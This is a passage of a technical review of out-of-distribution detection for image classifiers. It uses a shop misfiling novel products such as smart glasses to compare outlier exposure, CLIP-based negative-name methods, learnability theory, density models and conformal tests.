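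The experiment also suggests how much existing detectors lose by using the wrong features. In a second test, the researchers used both known and novel vectors to find a small set of useful directions, then computed Mahalanobis distance only in those. AUROC rose by more than ten points on average, which closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the vision transformers.

A shop can't easily copy this, because which directions help depends on the novel items. The 32 directions that helped a vision transformer detect one collection made it worse at detecting the other two. Directions that help detect smart glasses might likewise make a smartwatch harder to detect.

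GRAM does not have the same limit because it also uses earlier layers, which may retain details that the last hidden layer has lost. ODIN also uses more than the original feature vector because it shifts the image's pixels. For the smart glasses, this extra information would help only if it included something like the hinges or side arms, and these differed clearly from what the detector had recorded for laptops, phones and tablets.

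## Detectors that are given examples or names of unknown things

When a network's feature vectors don't distinguish smart glasses from phones, a detector needs information from another source. A shop can add photographs of other objects to the training set, or it can use a model that handles both images and text to compare each listing with the names of other objects.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and co-authors introduced in 2018, trains the classifier on a second collection of photographs that belong to none of the known categories. Its loss has two parts:

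loss = average over known items of [−log p_y(x)] + α · average over outliers of [−(1/K) · Σ_k log p_k(x′)]

The first part is the usual cross-entropy, where y is the correct category of the known item x. The second part is smallest when the classifier gives every category the same probability, 1/K, for an outlier x′. The constant α sets the weight of the second part.

Suppose one outlier is a digital camera, and the network gives it logits of 6.0 for phone, 1.7 for tablet and 1.0 for laptop. The second part of the loss is then 3.12, while its minimum is log 3, or 1.10. Its gradient for each logit is p_k − 1/K, or 0.65 for phone, −0.32 for tablet and −0.33 for laptop. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so it lowers the phone logit and raises the other two until all three are equal. If their average stays at 2.9, the energy score also falls, from 6.0 to 4.0.

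Training on outliers changes the result for smart glasses only through features that the outliers share with the glasses. A digital camera has a lens, so including it weakens the link between lenses and "phone", though real phones preserve part of that link. Including a sofa would not change the link, because a sofa has no lens.

*Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) notes that outlier exposure helps only if the outliers are diverse enough and do not overlap with the known categories. If a shop uses random pictures from the web as outliers and some of them show phones, which are a known category, one part of the loss raises the phone logit for pictures of phones while the other part lowers it.

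Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure can reduce a classifier's accuracy even with a suitable collection of outliers. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one with outliers from Tiny ImageNet. Outlier exposure improved the detection of new categories on most of their tests, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. But it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of known categories with a changed appearance, and it also reduced accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

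They attribute this to the second part of the loss, which trains the network to be uncertain over a wide range of inputs, including some known items. A blurred photo of a phone may look more like the outliers than like the sharp photos of phones in the training set. The shop would catch more new products but label its own poor photographs less accurately.

### An added "other" category

A shop could instead add the "other" category described earlier. The network learns this category's logit as it learns the rest, from whatever features separate the examples in the "other" folder from laptops, phones and tablets. If the folder contains mugs, shoes and lamps, those features might be handles, fabric and curved matte surfaces. Smart glasses have none of these but, like phones, they have a lens and dark glass, so the phone logit could still be the highest.

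Li and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training a ResNet-18 on two known categories, keyboards and porcupines, and an extra category filled with cups and skyscrapers. They then tested it on the other categories of CIFAR-100. The network put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra category, but it failed to classify hamsters and mice as novel. Hamsters and mice are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

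Smart glasses pose the same problem as the hamsters if the shop fills its folder with household goods. Adding e-readers, smartwatches, headphones and digital cameras would probably help more than adding a much larger number of sofas. But Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic in many applications to collect examples that represent what will turn up later.

### A more favourable result on apple leaves

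Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, reports much better results for both methods. The task was to sort photographs of apple leaves into five categories, four diseased and one healthy. Shah started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and used 1,600 varied photographs from another collection as outliers. The novel test images, none of them from the outlier collection, showed cars, textures and flowers. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five categories, followed by AUROC for each kind of novel image.

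| Method | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Added "other" category | 94.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

Energy fine-tuning also uses the outliers, but it trains the energy score directly. It penalises the model when a known item scores below one limit or an outlier scores above another. Unlike ordinary outlier exposure, it sets a target for the level of the logits as well as the gaps between them.

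Outlier exposure hardly changed accuracy in Shah's tests, whereas Li and colleagues saw accuracy fall. Training from scratch did not converge stably for Shah, who instead continued training a finished classifier at a much lower learning rate, and this may explain the difference. Shah measured accuracy only on photographs from the same collection as the training set, so the result doesn't show whether outlier exposure lowers accuracy on blurred or badly lit photographs of leaves.

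The near-perfect scores of the "other" category are harder to reconcile with the hamsters. The most likely explanation is an easier test. The known photographs all show apple leaves, so a network can reject cars and flowers by learning what an apple-leaf photograph looks like in general. Shah treats flowers as the near-OOD case, but an apple disease missing from the list would be a closer equivalent of the smart glasses. Shah removed some rarer classes from the original collection before training and gives no result for them.

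Two other details weaken the table as evidence for using outliers. Replacing softmax with five separate yes-or-no outputs, which lets every category get a low score at once, raised the AUROC on flowers almost as much as outlier exposure did, without any outliers. The paper also gives the softmax baseline on flowers as 41.5% in one place and 58% in another, so the size of the improvements over it is uncertain.

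Shah also tested WOODS, a method that Katz-Samuels and co-authors proposed in 2022 for unlabelled data. A shop has plenty of such data in its new listings, which are a mixture of ordinary products and a few novel ones. WOODS trains the network to accept as few of the unlabelled photographs as possible, while limiting how many known items it rejects and how badly it classifies them. Its AUROC on flowers was 76.2%, and Shah's initial settings cut validation accuracy by 20%. Half of the unlabelled photographs in this test were novel. If only one listing in a thousand were novel, WOODS would have far fewer novel examples to learn from.

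### Comparing a photograph with names

Names are easier to collect than photographs. A vision-language model such as CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn photographs and phrases into lists of numbers of the same length. According to *TagFog* (2024), CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from websites. Training increased each image's similarity to its own text and decreased its similarity to the texts of other images.

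To classify a listing, the shop encodes the photograph and each category name, usually inside a phrase such as "a photo of a phone". It then picks the name whose encoding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. The shop needs no training photographs of its own. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (2021) defined the corresponding detection task, in which the detector gets only the names of the known categories and has to reject anything that belongs to none of them.

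Three detectors show how the use of names developed. Maximum concept matching, or MCM (Ming and co-authors, 2022), uses only the known names. If s_c is the similarity between the photograph and the name of category c,

MCM score = max_c exp(s_c/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

This method computes softmax confidence from similarities instead of logits, so a photograph that matches all the known names poorly can still get a high score.

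NegLabel (Jiang and co-authors, 2024) adds a list of negative names, meaning names of things that are not known categories. The score is the known names' share of the total:

NegLabel score = Σ_known exp(s_c/τ) / [Σ_known exp(s_c/τ) + Σ_negative exp(s_m/τ)]

The negative names come from WordNet, a large database of English words. NegLabel keeps the entries least similar to the known names, typically 10,000 of them.

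EOE (Cao and co-authors, 2024) gets its negative names from a language model, which receives the known names and suggests plausible outliers. It also subtracts a penalty for the best-matching negative name. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, use this kind of score with a penalty weight β of 0.25:

EOE-type score = (largest share of a known name) − β · (largest share of a negative name)

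Both shares are softmax probabilities over the known and negative names together.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) uses the same temperature as NegLabel, τ = 0.01, which multiplies every similarity by 100. A name whose similarity is 0.03 higher than another's therefore gets about 20 times the weight.

Suppose the photograph of the smart glasses has a similarity of 0.24 to "phone", 0.22 to "tablet" and 0.20 to "laptop" (these numbers are invented). The table shows what happens with a single negative name.

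| Negative name | Its similarity | MCM | NegLabel | EOE-type score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.7% | 100% | 0.87 |
| "banana" | 0.15 | 86.7% | 99.99% | 0.87 |
| "eyeglasses" | 0.27 | 86.7% | 5.4% | −0.19 |

Adding "eyeglasses" to the list lowers the known names' share to about 5%, so almost any threshold would reject the listing. Adding "banana" makes almost no difference because the photograph looks even less like a banana than like a laptop. The added name has to match the photograph better than "phone" does, but it doesn't have to be exactly right, so "eyeglasses" works even if no one has thought of smart glasses.

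A long list of names can work even if none of them matches the photograph well. If the shop adds 10,000 irrelevant names, each with a similarity of 0.15, their weights add up and the known share falls to 48%. A clear photograph of a real phone, with similarities of 0.29, 0.24 and 0.21 to the three known names, would keep a known share of 99.2% against the same list. This helps to explain how NegLabel can detect unfamiliar objects with names chosen to be far from the known ones. The method works only when the photograph matches the known names less strongly than real products do, so it is less likely to help with an object that closely resembles a known product.

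### Which names to add

The shop can get the list wrong by leaving out a name it needs, as with "banana", or by adding a name that describes its own products. If it adds "smartphone" as a negative name, a real phone might have a similarity of 0.29 to both "phone" and "smartphone". The known share would then fall to about 50%, and the detector would reject ordinary phones. Researchers call such names false negatives.

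NegLabel reduces this risk by choosing distant names, but that tends to exclude things like e-readers and handheld game consoles. Rozumnyi and colleagues instead had a language model list 20 close relatives of every known category, which cut the average FPR95 from 74.6% to 58.6% on their own benchmark of hard cases. *NegAS* (2026), a method for finding objects within larger pictures, has GPT-4o suggest things that look like the known categories but have a different meaning. It then discards the suggestions most similar to the known names. This removes synonyms but could also remove the close relatives that the shop needs most.

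Other researchers try to correct or refine the list. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) corrects for the bias caused by false negatives when a detector takes its names from a large collection of text. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models*, argue that negative descriptions are often so broad that they overlap with known categories. They start with descriptions from a language model, then tune them so that the negative ones focus on features near the boundaries between categories.

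*Category-Extensible Out-of-Distribution Detection via Hierarchical Context Descriptions* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents CATEX, a method that learns two descriptions for each category, one of the category itself and one of look-alikes that don't belong to it. The descriptions are lists of numbers rather than readable words. Since no real look-alikes are available, CATEX creates artificial feature vectors near the category and keeps those that match a deliberately damaged version of the category's description better than the original.

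CATEX lowers a photograph's similarity to "phone" if the photograph also matches the description of phone look-alikes. The descriptions can be trained on separate lists of categories and merged later, so a shop that decided to sell smart glasses could train one description of smart glasses and one of their look-alikes, then add both to the existing set.

Liu and colleagues leave both of CLIP's encoders unchanged because retraining them can damage what they learned from the web. Other results support this choice. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that some versions of CLIP became worse detectors after further training, although training on a collection with 12,000 categories helped. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) applied outlier exposure to CLIP using 15 million images that CLIP had already learned from, and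 suggests that treating these familiar images as outliers probably damaged the original feature space.

### Detection with multimodal language models

A multimodal language model accepts images and text and replies in text. The simplest way to use one is to show it the listing, the three category names and a "none of these" option. Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024), in *Reflexive Guidance*, tested this with 200 ImageNet categories. They asked the model for its confidence in each category and in "none of these classes", then used the highest confidence in a known category as the detector score.

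GPT-4o accepted 22.3% of the novel images in NINCO and 39.0% of those in SSB-hard, the benchmark's two near-OOD collections. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 52.9% and 78.4%. These FPR95 figures exclude invalid replies, such as those with missing confidences, which made up 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies and almost 20% of Claude's. Kim and colleagues also observed that the models tended to avoid answers outside the list of options, even when they could identify objects well. Their method has the model suggest similar and dissimilar things for each image, then adds those names to the list.

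Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest, but cost is a more lasting problem. Kim and colleagues used only a quarter of each collection because of cost, time and request limits. A shop could send only suspicious listings to the large model, but it would then depend on a cheaper detector to flag the smart glasses as suspicious.

More recent methods mostly use the large model to write negative names and CLIP to do the scoring. *ANTS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this while the detector is in use.

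1. NegLabel scores the incoming photographs, and ANTS collects those with low scores as probable novel items.
2. A multimodal model, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, describes these photographs in short sentences that leave out the predicted label.
3. ANTS finds the known categories that CLIP has predicted most often, and LLaVA suggests look-alikes for those categories only.
4. ANTS computes one NegLabel-type score with the sentences and another with the look-alike names, then combines them. The weights depend on which of the two better separates the probable novel items.

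They tested it on the OpenOOD benchmark with all thousand ImageNet categories as known.

| Detector | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 79.0% | 68.5% |
| EOE | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| NegLabel | 68.2% | 27.3% |
| ANTS | 61.0% | 15.4% |

ANTS was the best of these detectors on both kinds of novel image, but it still accepted three in five near-OOD items. Its near-OOD AUROC was 82.2%, compared with 76.9% for NegLabel. In the OpenOOD results described earlier, the simplest baseline, softmax confidence from a classifier trained on ImageNet, reached 76.0%. Using names therefore made up for having no training photographs, but only ANTS, the more elaborate method, clearly improved on that baseline.

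The sentences help mainly with far-OOD items, and the look-alike names help with near-OOD ones. With sentences alone, FPR95 was 19.2% on far-OOD items but 73.7% on near-OOD ones. A sentence such as "a dark device on a white background" would fit a phone and smart glasses equally well. Look-alike names for the selected categories lowered the near-OOD figure to 63.1%. When Zhu and colleagues generated look-alike names for all thousand categories, the near-OOD figure was 74.4%, worse than NegLabel's. They attribute this to false negatives.

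That conflicts with Rozumnyi and colleagues' finding that names closely related to all thousand categories work better than distant ones. The two teams used different instructions, language models and test images, and the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k are unusually close to known categories, which favours closely related names. The disagreement matters little for a shop with three categories, because the shop can check the whole list by hand.

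ANTS runs quickly because it seldom calls LLaVA. On a consumer graphics card it took 2.84 milliseconds per image on average, compared with 2.61 for NegLabel, so 100,000 listings would take under five minutes. However, it needs enough graphics memory to hold LLaVA as well.

ANTS's dependence on past photographs could be a more serious problem. Novel items are plentiful in the benchmark, where SSB-hard has 49,000 images, about as many as the ImageNet validation set. Suppose a shop has 100 novel listings among 100,000, and 5% of its known products score low enough to be collected in the first step. ANTS keeps the lower-scoring half of that pool, about 2,550 photographs. Even if all 100 novel listings were among them, 96% would show known products, and LLaVA would write negative sentences that describe the shop's own phones.

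Xu and colleagues avoid this by preparing the names in advance. For near-OOD detection, their method shows a multimodal model one typical photograph of each known category and asks it to name things that look similar but belong to other categories. For far-OOD detection, a language model first suggests unrelated things, an image generator draws them, and the multimodal model uses the drawings to suggest more names.

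They tested the near-OOD version on two small subsets of ImageNet, with 10 and 20 categories, using each in turn as the known set. FPR95 was 3.8% with the 10 categories as known and 5.2% with the 20, compared with 7.0% and 6.4% for EOE. When they supplied the true names of the novel categories, FPR95 fell to 0.2% both times. Evidently CLIP could separate these images almost perfectly given the right names, and the earlier errors came from not having them.

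These figures are encouraging because a list of ten categories is closer to the shop's three than a list of a thousand is. But the method hardly helped on the full ImageNet list, where the average improvement over EOE was less than one point. Reported results for EOE, the baseline, also vary widely. Xu and colleagues give it an average FPR95 of 58% to 60% on four far-OOD collections, while Zhu and colleagues give it 30% on collections with the same names. Differences between setups can evidently be much larger than the improvements either team reports. The method took only slightly longer to run than EOE, at about 125 minutes compared with 120 on one data-centre processor, with a food collection as the known set.

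### Whether the model has already seen smart glasses

CLIP's 400 million training images probably include some smart glasses, with captions that name them. If so, detecting them as unknown doesn't show that the model can handle something new. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, calls this problem information leakage. It argues that tests mostly use common objects, which inevitably overlap with CLIP's training data. A detector may then recognise the supposedly unknown object directly instead of inferring that it is unknown, which is the ability the test was meant to measure.

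Another survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), responds by changing the definition of OOD for CLIP-based detectors: an input is OOD if it belongs to none of the category names the user supplied, regardless of what the model saw in pretraining. Kim and colleagues also say that the usual definition, based on the training distribution, is hard to apply to models trained on such broad data.

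This definition suits the shop, which wants to keep the smart glasses out of the phone section whether or not the model has seen a pair before. It even helps if the model has. If the photograph has a similarity of 0.31 to "smart glasses", adding that name cuts the known share to 0.1%, and the shop also learns what the product is.

The objection still matters when the shop wants to predict how well the detector will work on next year's products. The training data contains no images of a product launched after pretraining and no captions that name it. No published study appears to have measured detection on such products, so what follows is reasoning rather than a finding.

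A new product could often be detected by its resemblance to an object among the negative names. Even a model that had never seen smart glasses could match them to "eyeglasses", because it learned that name from ordinary pairs. Detection is harder when the new product most resembles something on the shop's own list. For example, a flat pocket device that has a small screen and a camera but is not a phone might have similarities of 0.25 to "phone", 0.22 to "tablet" and 0.19 to "laptop", with "remote control" the closest negative name at 0.21. The known share would be 98.3%, and the shop would file the device under phones. Adding the product's name to the negative names might not help, since sellers may not have settled on one and the text encoder would have no images to connect it with.

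A straightforward test would use a model whose training data end on a known date and photographs of new kinds of product launched after that date. The known items should also include phones launched after that date. Otherwise, the detector could score well just by distinguishing recent designs from older ones.

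## What can be proved about detecting unseen classes

Without outlier photographs or lists of names, a detector has no information about novel products and must learn only from the shop's photographs of laptops, phones and tablets. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove that, in general, no method can learn from known items alone to reject everything else. They then look for conditions under which a method can.

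### What a guarantee would require

Fang and colleagues describe each situation a detector might face as a domain. A domain has one distribution that produces known items with their labels, another that produces novel items, and a share α of incoming photographs that are novel. A detector h gives each photograph either a known label or the extra label "novel". Its risk is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_known(h) + α · R_novel(h)

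where R_known and R_novel are its average losses on known and novel items. If every mistake costs 1, these are error rates.

The learning algorithm receives only n labelled photographs of known items. Detection is learnable, for a given set of domains and a given family of detectors, if the risk of a single algorithm converges to the family's lowest possible risk as n grows, in every domain and for every α.

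Ordinary classification has a guarantee like this for all distributions, provided the family of classifiers is not too rich, but detection does not, because the training photographs are the same whatever the new products turn out to be. Two shops could train on identical data and end up with the same detector, even if one later receives smart glasses and the other receives e-readers.

### When known and novel items overlap

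Suppose 10% of phone photographs and 50% of smart glasses photographs are close-ups of a dark panel, and nobody can tell which product a close-up shows. All other photographs are easy to tell apart. The shop has to accept or reject the close-ups.

| Share of novel items | Risk if it accepts close-ups | Risk if it rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.9% |
| 16.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 5.0% |

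Accepting is better when the share of novel items, α, is below 16.7%, and rejecting is better above that. The risk of any fixed detector changes along a straight line as α grows, but the lowest possible risk switches from the line for accepting to the line for rejecting at 16.7%, so no single detector can achieve it at every α.

Fang and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition for learnability. At every α, the lowest possible risk must equal (1 − α) times the lowest R_known plus α times the lowest R_novel. In the example, that sum is always zero, because accepting everything makes no mistakes on known items and rejecting everything makes none on novel ones. But the lowest possible risk reaches 8.3% for some α, so the condition fails.

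If novel inputs are unrestricted, some domains will have this kind of overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is then not learnable for any family of detectors that contains more than one way of dividing inputs into known and novel.

Knowing α in advance removes part of the difficulty. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) defines learnability with α known in advance, and under this definition detection can be learnable despite some overlap. But "learnable" only means that a detector can get close to the best possible performance. A shop that knew novel items were one in a thousand would be right to accept the close-ups, even though this would put half of its smart glasses photographs in the phone section.

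*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem remains even when detectors are judged by AUROC, which doesn't depend on α or on a threshold. Suppose half of a shop's known photographs are front views and half are camera close-ups. Half of the smart glasses photographs look exactly like the camera close-ups, half of the e-reader photographs look exactly like the front views, and the remaining photographs of both new products are easy to reject. Ranking front views above close-ups gives an AUROC of 0.875 against smart glasses and 0.625 against e-readers. The opposite ranking swaps the two figures, and a tie gives 0.75 against both. The better ranking depends on which product arrives, and that can't be learned from the known photographs.

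### When they never overlap

Detection can be impossible to learn even when no photograph of a novel product could also be a photograph of a known one. Fang and colleagues prove this for families with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can divide into known and novel in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension, and the theorem's other two conditions are mild.

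The difficulty comes from the gaps between training photographs. If the shop has pictures of one phone with a small lens and another with a large lens, they don't determine whether a picture between them shows next year's phone or a pair of smart glasses. Garov and Chaudhuri extend the result to detectors of any kind, and to a weaker form of learnability in which the number of photographs needed may differ from domain to domain. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

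For fully connected networks, and for detectors that threshold softmax confidence or the energy score, Fang and colleagues show that when known and novel items never overlap, some network size makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, although the number of possible pictures with 150,528 values and 256 levels for each has more than 362,000 digits. A detector that accepts only exact copies of its training photographs could satisfy the definition of learnability, but it would be no use to a shop because it would first need training on nearly every picture of a phone that ever occurs.

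### Conditions that make detection learnable

Proving more useful guarantees requires assumptions about how known and novel items relate. The first three rows of the table come from Fang and colleagues, and the last two come from Garov and Chaudhuri, who also study the third row.

| Assumption | What it means for the shop |
|---|---|
| The known distribution is one of a finite list, and a single detector is nearly optimal on known items and on every possible kind of novel item at once | One rule has to work for smart glasses, smartwatches, e-readers and anything else that might arrive |
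| Known and novel items together cover all possible inputs, with no region extremely rare or extremely common, and some detector in a limited family is perfect | No kind of phone photograph can be so rare that training is likely to miss it |
| Every novel item is more than a distance τ from every known item | Smart glasses never come close to looking like a phone |
| Known and novel items don't overlap, and the density of one of the two changes gradually | If one view of a phone is common, slightly different views are fairly common too |
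| Known and novel items don't overlap, and known items are spread over a region without holes or dents | Anything between a phone and a laptop is also a known product |

The last assumption is doubtful for smart glasses, whose phone-like panels and laptop-like hinges might put them between the two.

The third assumption, a gap between known and novel items, gives the clearest example of how a guarantee can work. Garov and Chaudhuri propose accepting a photograph only if it could not be novel in any domain consistent with the training set. If the gap is τ, the detector accepts everything within τ of a training photograph. It never accepts a novel item, and it rejects fewer known ones as the training photographs fill in the region where known items occur. Fang and colleagues note that the nearest-neighbour detector also becomes reliable under this assumption, if the input space is suitably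 limited and the known categories are learnable.

The number of photographs needed can be enormous. Suppose each photograph is described by a list of numbers, and the distance between two photographs is the largest difference between corresponding numbers. If known items fill a cube with sides of length 10τ, each training photograph covers a smaller cube with sides of length 2τ. Covering the large cube takes at least 5 photographs if each is described by one number, and at least about 9.8 million if each is described by ten. Feature vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, so the approach is practical only if known items occupy a small part of the space.

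The gap also has to exist in whatever space the detector uses. Images of smart glasses and phones differ in their pixels, but a network may discard the difference, as Li and colleagues' network did with cats and dogs. Fang and colleagues say that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap and so may not be learnable, but they do not establish when near-OOD detection is feasible.

A shop can't verify any of these assumptions from its own photographs, because each is partly a claim about products it has not seen. The negative theorems, however, concern the worst case in a large set of domains. They rule out a detector that works for all possible novel products, but they don't imply that a given detector will miss the smart glasses. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties.

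### Why density is not a way out

A shop could instead estimate how common each kind of photograph is among its known products, and reject those with a low density. Bishop suggested this in 1994. It needs no novel examples, but it supplies only part of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule,

P(novel | x) / P(known | x) = [α / (1 − α)] · [p(x | novel) / p(x | known)]

The density of known products is only the denominator of the last fraction, so two photographs with the same density among known products can have very different chances of being novel.

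Li and colleagues give an example with one number x per item. Known items follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel items follow N(2,1). The correct known density is highest at 0, so a detector that uses it ranks items by how close they are to 0. Let K be a random known item and N a random novel one. The known item ranks higher when N² − K² is positive, which means that N − K and N + K have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.921. Therefore

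AUROC by density = 0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855

A detector that uses only position, treating smaller x as more familiar, is right whenever K is less than N. Its AUROC is 0.921, and its FPR95 is 36%, compared with 48% for density.

The density detector rejects x = −2.5 before x = 1.5, even though the density of novel items is 2.7 times that of known items at 1.5 and only 0.0009 times at −2.5. A better model of the known items wouldn't fix this, because the model is already exact. The table shows what happens when the shop models known items as N(μ,1) and sets μ wrongly. The error in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model is from the true distribution.

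| Mean μ of the model | Error of the model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| Towards −∞ | Grows without limit | Approaches 0.921 |

Two models can fit the known products equally badly, yet one can be excellent at detecting new kinds of product and the other useless. A shop therefore can't tell which one it has by measuring how well its model fits known products.

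The example favours position, which works only because the novel items lie to the right. If half of them followed N(−2,1) instead, position's AUROC would fall to 0.5, while density's would stay at 0.855. Density is therefore a reasonable hedge for a shop that doesn't know where novel products will lie.

Flagging low-density items as novel gives results that depend on how the shop records its data. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) bases its argument on this dependence. Suppose brightness x runs from 0 to 1 and known items have density 2x, so a bright item at 0.9 has nine times the density of a dim one at 0.1. If the shop stores y = x² instead, the density of y is 1 everywhere, and the detector can no longer rank items, even though the photographs are the same. The ratio p(x | novel)/p(x | known) doesn't change, because the conversion multiplies both densities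 by the same factor.

Density can also reflect distinctions unrelated to novelty. Suppose half of a shop's listings are phones, spread evenly over 1,000 models, and half are tablets, spread evenly over 10. A density model that captures these frequencies gives each phone model a probability of 0.05% and each tablet model 5%. Phones then look more novel than tablets because each model is a hundred times less probable, though both categories are known. Li and colleagues use the same argument with breeds of dogs and cats, and conclude that a detector needs a coarser description of its inputs. The choice of which details to leave out depends on what counts as novel.

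### Image generators that prefer foreign images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the density approach on real images. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is an image generator that can compute the exact density it assigns to a picture. They reported densities in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. Test pictures from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46, and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each picture contains 3,072 values, so the log density of the house-number photographs was about 3,300 bits higher on average.

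A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, two other kinds of generative model, behaved the same way. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images, so the effect ran in only one direction.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect in a simplified version of Glow to the location and variance of the data and the curvature of the model. To see how variance can matter, suppose each of the 3,072 numbers follows N(0,1) in known pictures but has a standard deviation of only 0.5 in novel ones. Novel pictures then lie about 28 units from the centre, while known pictures nearly always lie within a few units of 55. Novel pictures are therefore nearer the centre, where the known density is highest. Almost no known pictures lie in that region because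 its volume is so small.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea. Its test compares a picture's likelihood with the usual range for known pictures and flags values that are too high as well as too low. It detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases from the earlier study.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the effect appears particularly when new data are simpler than the training set. According to *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), simple images vary in few independent directions, so a model can give them high density while assigning little total probability to the region around them, which would explain why models do not generate such images. The paper's detector therefore checks both the likelihood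 and the estimated number of these directions, and it clearly outperformed likelihood alone.

This could be a problem for a shop. A photo of thin-framed smart glasses on a white background is simple because it is mostly background, and a density model might assign it a higher density than a photo of a typical phone.

Typicality also requires assumptions. Li and colleagues point out that it depends on which property one checks. In the example with 3,072 numbers, a picture made entirely of zeros has an extremely unusual length but an ordinary average, while the reverse is true of a picture made entirely of ones.

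Newer generators can still fail to detect unseen classes. A diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet detected photographs of plants and animals fairly well but failed badly on textures. In a series of models trained on faces, detection of CIFAR-10 pictures eventually got worse as the models fitted faces better.

### The guarantee that does exist

A shop can get a guarantee about false alarms without assuming anything about novel products. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a test that works with any detector score. The shop sets aside n photographs of known products and compares the new item's score with theirs:

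p = (1 + number of held-out items that score no higher than the new item) / (n + 1)

Suppose 300 of 999 held-out items score no higher than the smart glasses. The glasses' p-value is then 301/1,000, or 0.301. A shop that rejects items with a p-value of 0.05 or less would accept the glasses. It would reject them only if 49 or fewer held-out items scored that low.

The guarantee holds because the score of a new phone from the same source as the held-out items is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 combined scores. Its chance of being in the lowest 50 is therefore 5%, or less if there are ties. The shop doesn't need to model its products or assume anything about how the scores are distributed.

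The argument applies only to known products, so it doesn't establish how many novel items the test will catch. A score drawn at random would satisfy the same guarantee for known products, and would catch 5% of smart glasses. That guarantee also fails if the new phones differ from the held-out ones, for example because sellers have started using darker photographs.

The 5% is also an average over possible held-out sets. With 999 items, the false alarm rate for a particular set would usually be between about 3.5% and 6.5%. Bates and colleagues give a method whose guarantee applies to the set the shop has. Their techniques also bound the false alarm rate at every threshold at once, so the shop can choose a threshold after seeing the scores.

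They prove that conformal p-values can also control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged items that are really known. This matters when novel items are rare, but it takes more held-out data. The usual procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, flags k of m items only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most q · k/m, where q is the permitted rate. If a shop wants to flag about 100 of its 100,000 listings with q = 10%, the limit is 0.0001. With 999 held-out items, no p-value can be below 0.001, so the shop would need roughly 10,000 held-out items. Even then, the procedure finds the smart glasses only if they score lower than almost every known product.

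### Whether detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues go further than saying that detection lacks guarantees, and call the use of ordinary classifiers to detect unseen classes "a wholly misspecified enterprise". Confidence-based detectors measure whether the classifier is uncertain between known labels, and distance-based detectors measure whether a feature vector is unusual. Neither directly measures whether the product is new.

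Part of their case concerns ensembles and Bayesian methods, which measure how much plausible versions of a classifier disagree. As the training set grows, fewer versions remain plausible, and with unlimited data the disagreement disappears. New kinds of product would still exist, so disagreement can't measure novelty. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks as known categories, a Bayesian version of the final layer got worse at detecting unseen classes as its training set grew.

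That argument is strongest for a small model such as a single layer, where enough data determines every weight. A large network might have many possible sets of weights that give the same outputs for all known products but different outputs for smart glasses, and more photographs of phones would not remove those differences.

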